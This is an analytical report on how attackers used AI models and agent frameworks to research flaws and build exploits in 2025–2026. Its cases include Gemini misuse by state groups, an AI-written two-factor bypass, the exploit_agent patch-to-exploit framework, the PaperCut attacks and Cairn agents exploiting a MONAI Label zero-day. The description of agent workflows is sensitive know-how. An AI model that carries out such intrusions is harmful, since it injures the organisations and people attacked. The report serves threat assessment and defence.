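UNC4899, a North Korean group known for attacking victims through their suppliers (supply-chain attacks), used Gemini to research vulnerabilities and exploit development. GTIG thought the group was probably preparing to target modern browsers and the devices at the edge of company networks. Four months later, Microsoft's Greg Schlomer said he didn't know of North Korean hackers using AI for vulnerability research. Google had already published this case, but each company sees mainly its own users.

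Another suspected Chinese actor used Gemini for help with cloud systems and other technology it did not know well. This is some evidence of uplift, since the help went beyond routine work, but GTIG classed the activity as a productivity gain, like those it had described in January. It did the same with several other cases in the report that announced the new phase.

GTIG also studied AI tools that criminals advertised on English- and Russian-language forums. Almost every notable tool offered help with phishing. Some advertised "vulnerability exploitation", by which GTIG meant supplying public research or searching for existing vulnerabilities. Neither involves writing a new exploit. The adverts show only what sellers claimed the tools could do.

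As O'Flaherty reports, Leonard said at the launch of the research that the safeguards on mainstream models had driven many criminals to unrestricted underground ones. But some of these apparent alternatives ran on mainstream models. GTIG's next report found that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a custom, self-hosted AI for attackers, actually used commercial products, including Gemini.

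### February 2026: automating the search for flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025. Its most relevant cases involve two Chinese groups that wanted to automate parts of vulnerability research.

APT31 used Gemini to analyse vulnerabilities and write testing plans for specific targets in the United States. Its work covered remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on a machine over a network, and SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a website's database queries. In one case the group said it was trying out Hexstrike, software that connects language models to security-testing tools. GTIG regarded the activity as reconnaissance and did not report a finished exploit or a break-in.

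The other group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week to fix code, do research and develop tools for its intrusions. TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage* adds that it developed scanners for web servers and web shells, which let an intruder control a server through a web page. UNC795 also worked on an AI tool for auditing code. Software companies use such tools to find and fix their own flaws, but an attacker can use one to look for unreported flaws. GTIG did not say whether the tool found any. Gemini refused to help the group create capabilities that broke Google's rules, but GTIG did not say whether these included exploits.

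APT42 also reappeared, researching exploitation techniques and using Gemini to generate and debug code for malicious tools. GTIG also described HONESTCUE, malware that obtained code from Gemini for downloading and running a second program. Like PROMPTFLUX, it was an experiment with malware that calls a model, not an example of exploit writing.

GTIG could now connect what attackers asked Gemini with what they did afterwards in cases of phishing. The group UNC6418 used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and soon sent phishing messages to all of them. GTIG described no comparable link between a request for help with an exploit and a successful attack.

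GTIG wrote that it had not yet seen government-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". Attackers could still do considerable damage without such a breakthrough, for example by developing n-day exploits faster. The statement also doesn't rule out smaller gains like those GTIG had reported since January 2025.

### Exploit writing in the three reports

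The strongest evidence of exploit writing is the China-linked actor's work on public scripts in the November 2025 report, not the malware behind that report's "new phase" claim. The January report mostly describes questions about published flaws, and its one reference to proof-of-concept code is too vague to be strong evidence. The February cases involve finding and analysing flaws, which comes before exploit writing. They could matter more in the long run, because a group that can automate this work can search many more systems for flaws.

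None of the three reports describes a zero-day exploit written with Gemini, or an n-day exploit written with Gemini's help that was shown to work on a victim. The evidence from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) up to February 2026 therefore supports its claim of productivity gains better than any claim that Gemini had given attackers new exploits. In May 2026, GTIG reported for the first time a zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI.

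## Exploits built with AI and found in attacks, May to November 2026

Until early 2026, GTIG's evidence on exploits came mostly from what attackers typed into Gemini. Between May and November, GTIG, Amazon and several security companies published cases that began with exploit code and attack software that investigators found in attackers' possession.

### A bypass of two-factor authentication

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that prominent criminals had joined forces to attack many organisations at once, and that one of their exploits was a zero-day. The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication (a second check after the password, often a code from a phone) in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems through a web page. GTIG alerted the vendor and wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use.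 The Next Web omitted the "may" and reported that Google had stopped the attack. It also quoted Google as saying that the criminals had "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation", so the plan was probably serious.

The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, but only for someone who already had a valid username and password. Criminals trade stolen passwords in bulk, and the exploit would have let a group with the right list log in to accounts that two-factor authentication had protected.

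The flaw was a logic error. The developer had hard-coded an exception that the program wrongly trusted. Common automatic tools are bad at finding such errors. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and detects crashes, but this flaw causes no crash because the program runs as written. Static analysis tools scan the code for known dangerous patterns, such as outside input that reaches a sensitive function unchecked, and a wrongly trusted exception need not match any of them. Finding the error means recognizing that one part of the code requires a second check for everyone while another part exempts someone, and a language model can read both parts and detect the contradiction. GTIG thought the leading models were good at this, although they still struggled with the complicated permission systems of large companies.

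### Evidence from the style of the code

GTIG did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, so it had no record of their prompts and looked for signs of AI use in the script itself. The script had detailed help menus, textbook formatting, and many explanatory notes like those in programming lessons. It also included an invented severity score on CVSS, the standard ten-point scale for vulnerabilities.

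Of these features, the score is the strongest evidence of AI use. A flaw that nobody has reported has no official score, and a criminal has little reason to invent one for a private tool. A model might well add a score because descriptions of vulnerabilities usually include one.

GTIG had "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The script is stronger evidence that a model wrote the exploit than that it found the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code. Models are good at finding this kind of flaw, but skilled human reviewers find such flaws too. The case shows that criminals had an AI-written exploit for a previously unknown flaw. It is unclear how much the model added to their abilities, especially since the group already had a record of mass attacks.

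### Thousands of prompts about known flaws

The same report described state-backed groups that used models on a larger scale than before. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different CVEs and check proof-of-concept exploits. GTIG wrote that this gave the group a stronger arsenal than it could practically have managed without AI. Two years earlier, Microsoft had found Emerald Sleet asking a model about a single old flaw.

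Checking exploits in bulk helps attackers even when each exploit is public, because sorting the published proofs of concept that work from those that don't takes patience. GTIG did not report how many exploits APT45 ended up with or whether it used any of them on a victim.

Other attackers experimented with a collection of more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases, gathered by a Chinese bug-reporting platform between 2010 and 2016, which helps a model read code more as an expert would. Some also ran agents alongside deliberately vulnerable practice systems. GTIG took this as a sign that they wanted to make their exploits more reliable before using them. A suspected Chinese actor used two agentic tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Strix automatically searched for vulnerabilities and checked that they were real.

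### What GTIG had not yet seen in September

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published its next report on 8 September 2026. According to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, GTIG said that it had yet to see anyone attack real targets with a fully autonomous system. As worded, the statement covered all autonomous attacks, including those that don't use zero-days. GTIG's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published in October, described the September finding in more gradual terms, saying that the most advanced attackers were beginning to move from basic prompting to agentic workflows.

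The statement described what GTIG had observed by then, but it was already slightly out of date. On the day the report came out, an attacker used AI agents to attack universities in East Asia, though Amazon did not publish the case until November.

### exploit_agent

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported on 16 November that this had changed. The central case in its report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, was a framework named exploit_agent. Investigators found it on an attacker's internet-exposed staging server, a machine used to prepare attacks. According to Riley, the framework was connected to several leading commercial models and to others that ran locally. It continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it automatically.

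GTIG said this was the first time attackers had used an AI framework to turn patches into exploits with no human in the loop. In the GTG-1002 campaign, by contrast, a person had approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation. Somebody still had to set up exploit_agent and supply the keys for the models, and victim data suggested that the operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

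The configuration file contained a comment in Russian with an instruction for whoever set up the framework to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". This reads much like a chatbot's reply to its user, so a model may have written part of the framework too. The use of Russian is some evidence about the operator, but it doesn't establish a nationality.

GTIG did not disclose how many of the framework's attacks succeeded. The server held data taken from victims, so the operator had broken into at least one system. But the server also held scripts for guessing passwords, installing web shells, and removing rival attackers' web shells. Any of the stolen data could have come from a guessed password instead of an exploit written by a model.

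### Why patched flaws suit models

An attacker can learn where to look for a flaw by comparing a program's code before and after a patch. The two versions may differ in only a few lines, and those lines show what the developer thought was wrong. Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, adds that release notes and public research often explain the rest. A model can read all of this in one session, whereas searching for a zero-day may mean reading a whole program without knowing whether it contains a flaw.

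For these reasons, GTIG thought attackers might find it more efficient to use models on n-days than to hunt for zero-days. A test by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, supports this. AWS ran its own security-testing agent on 37 recently disclosed flaws, each set up in a live test system, and reported that the agent exploited 33. The agent started with a web address and a one-line hint. AWS sells the agent. No defenders were watching the test systems, so the result shows what can be done with a published flaw under good conditions.

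Open-source web applications are an obvious target because their old and new code is public, and many small organisations run them without staff to update them promptly.

### PaperCut

Attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers and used them as zero-days in late August 2026. After the flaws became public, both defenders and attackers quickly built exploits with the help of models.

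| Time | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late August, before disclosure | Unidentified attackers | Used the two flaws together as zero-days |
| Within a day of disclosure | Security researchers, including Huntress Labs | Generated working exploits with language models |
| Four days after disclosure | Attackers in a campaign tracked by GreyNoise | Began attacks that hit hundreds of organisations, with exploits that they are believed to have built with language models |

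The researchers' one-day figure shows that a competent team with a model could write the exploit that fast, not that criminals did. The attackers needed at most four days, and they may have finished earlier and spent the rest of the time finding targets. In one case, GreyNoise found that the attackers went from a first foothold to control of the victim's whole Windows network within minutes.

The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) reported that a suspected Russian-speaking actor had used AI-assisted workflows to compromise at least 440 PaperCut installations. In October, the security company Hunt.io provided more direct evidence in *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit*, which reconstructs an AI-driven attack process from directories that an attacker had left open on the internet. The victims were in more than 45 countries. The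 directories contained exploit code and written instructions for agents. Such instructions are much better evidence than tidy comments, because they show what the attacker wanted a model to do.

Still, somebody had a working exploit for these flaws before they became public, and nobody has reported that AI helped to write it. The models probably helped more people get an equivalent exploit within days, which is what mattered for the hundreds of organisations that hadn't yet updated.

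### Cairn and MONAI Label

On 20 November 2026, Amazon published the clearest case so far of AI agents finding and exploiting an unknown flaw. AWS wrote that a "Chinese-nexus" actor had given its agents a simple goal, "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a target machine. The agents discovered a zero-day in a piece of open-source software and used it to break in.

The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source framework that takes a starting point and an objective in plain language and coordinates several agents to reach that objective. Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026) reports that the operator had left a Cairn server open to anyone on the internet. Amazon's analysts found the server on 10 September and could read the operator's prompts and the agents' output. The campaign had begun on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours. Greig's *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI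 tool to discover apparent zero-day* (2026) reports that the prompts were in Simplified Chinese and the timestamps in China Standard Time. Both would be easy to fake, and Amazon had only moderate confidence in the Chinese connection.

Most of the agents' efforts failed. In one operation they took 148 actions over 16 hours against a university's database, including trying the old Log4Shell flaw, without success. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, stressed that they had worked "without breaks, sleep, or working-hour constraints". But a human intruder might have given up much sooner. In another operation, the agents spent more than six hours testing over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords.

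The successful attempt targeted an application for medical images. Amazon did not name it, but Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, identifies it from its maintainers' advisory as MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images with AI. The flaw was a path traversal, in which a program accepts a file name from a user that points outside the folder where files are supposed to go. The agents took about 11 minutes to get from mapping the application's interface to writing files anywhere on the server. Reed points out that full control came in a later session, not within 11 minutes as some headlines said.

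Amazon was highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day because it found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of it. There is a small chance that somebody had found it before and kept quiet, but the agents' output shows them working it out during the attack. The maintainers rated the flaw critical. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American cybersecurity agency CISA then added it to its list of flaws that government agencies must patch.

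The operator played a small but important part, choosing the universities, supplying their network addresses and setting the goal. According to Amazon, the agents then planned and adjusted their approach "without the operator choosing each next step". Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* explains that the operator stepped in again later, directing the agents through a tunnel into a second university's network. Amazon inferred that the attacker had used the same flaw to enter that network. Greig states this as a fact, but the evidence is weaker than for the first university.

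This is much stronger evidence of AI discovery than GTIG had in May, because Amazon could follow the agents' work from the first look at the application to the break-in, while GTIG had to guess from a finished script who had found the flaw. The MONAI Label flaw was less impressive, since path traversal is an old and well-understood type, and a good human tester who examined the application might have found it just as easily. However, the operator didn't have to be a good tester, or even know that the application existed. Amazon's account doesn't establish how skilled the operator was, but the recorded instructions required very little skill.

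### Noisy tools and careless operators

Cairn has appeared in other attacks. Riley reports that GTIG saw an attacker use it during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector, and that another actor used a customised platform based on PentAGI, a similar tool, to scan organisations in Asia between late August and early October. In September, the company Gambit Security described criminals who used Cairn to break into online retailers. Snorre (2026), in *Inside Cairn*, found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels that were probably part of malicious operations, and many that seemed to belong to legitimate security testers.

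GTIG considered these frameworks noisy. An agent left to itself tries many things, and each attempt can leave a trace in the target's logs. Defenders should notice 30,000 password guesses in six hours, for instance. But the noise only helps defenders who are watching and can react in time. Moses warned that an agent that finds and exploits a zero-day in minutes finishes before many security teams have assessed the first alert. The frameworks may also become less noisy, because an operator can tell agents to go slowly or stick to one promising method.

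The operators of exploit_agent, the Cairn server and the PaperCut toolkit all left their own machines exposed, which let investigators examine them. Attackers who secured their servers would be missing from this evidence. They are plausibly more capable, so these cases may understate what skilled groups do with the same tools. The cases may also overstate how often such attempts succeed, because investigators are probably less likely to publish reports on servers full of failed attempts.

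Google had a commercial reason to emphasise the shift to autonomous attacks. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presented the shift together with Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini to stop such attacks. Faisal reports that Google titled its summary of the November findings "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

### Counting zero-days

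Google Threat Intelligence Group's (GTIG) *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, concluded from statistics that AI was "measurably changing the pace" of both discovery and exploitation. If AI were giving many attackers new exploits, the number of zero-days used in attacks might be expected to rise. As a baseline, SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) gives GTIG's total for 2025 as 90, below an earlier record of 100.

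A monthly or yearly rise from that level would not show that AI had caused it. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was public, and it warns that its numbers change as past incidents come to light and may not include every case. Like a provider's count of malicious accounts, the total can therefore rise just because investigators find more. Defenders also use AI to examine suspicious activity, so AI could increase the number of zero-days detected without helping any attacker. One campaign can add more than one flaw to the total, as the PaperCut attackers did with two. The total reached its record of 100 before GTIG had reported any zero-day exploit built with AI, so it also changes for other reasons.

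The zero-day count can also leave out effects of AI. The two-factor bypass may not be included, because GTIG may have stopped it before anyone used it. Faster attacks on patched flaws, which GTIG thinks may be the more efficient use of models, do not add to the count.
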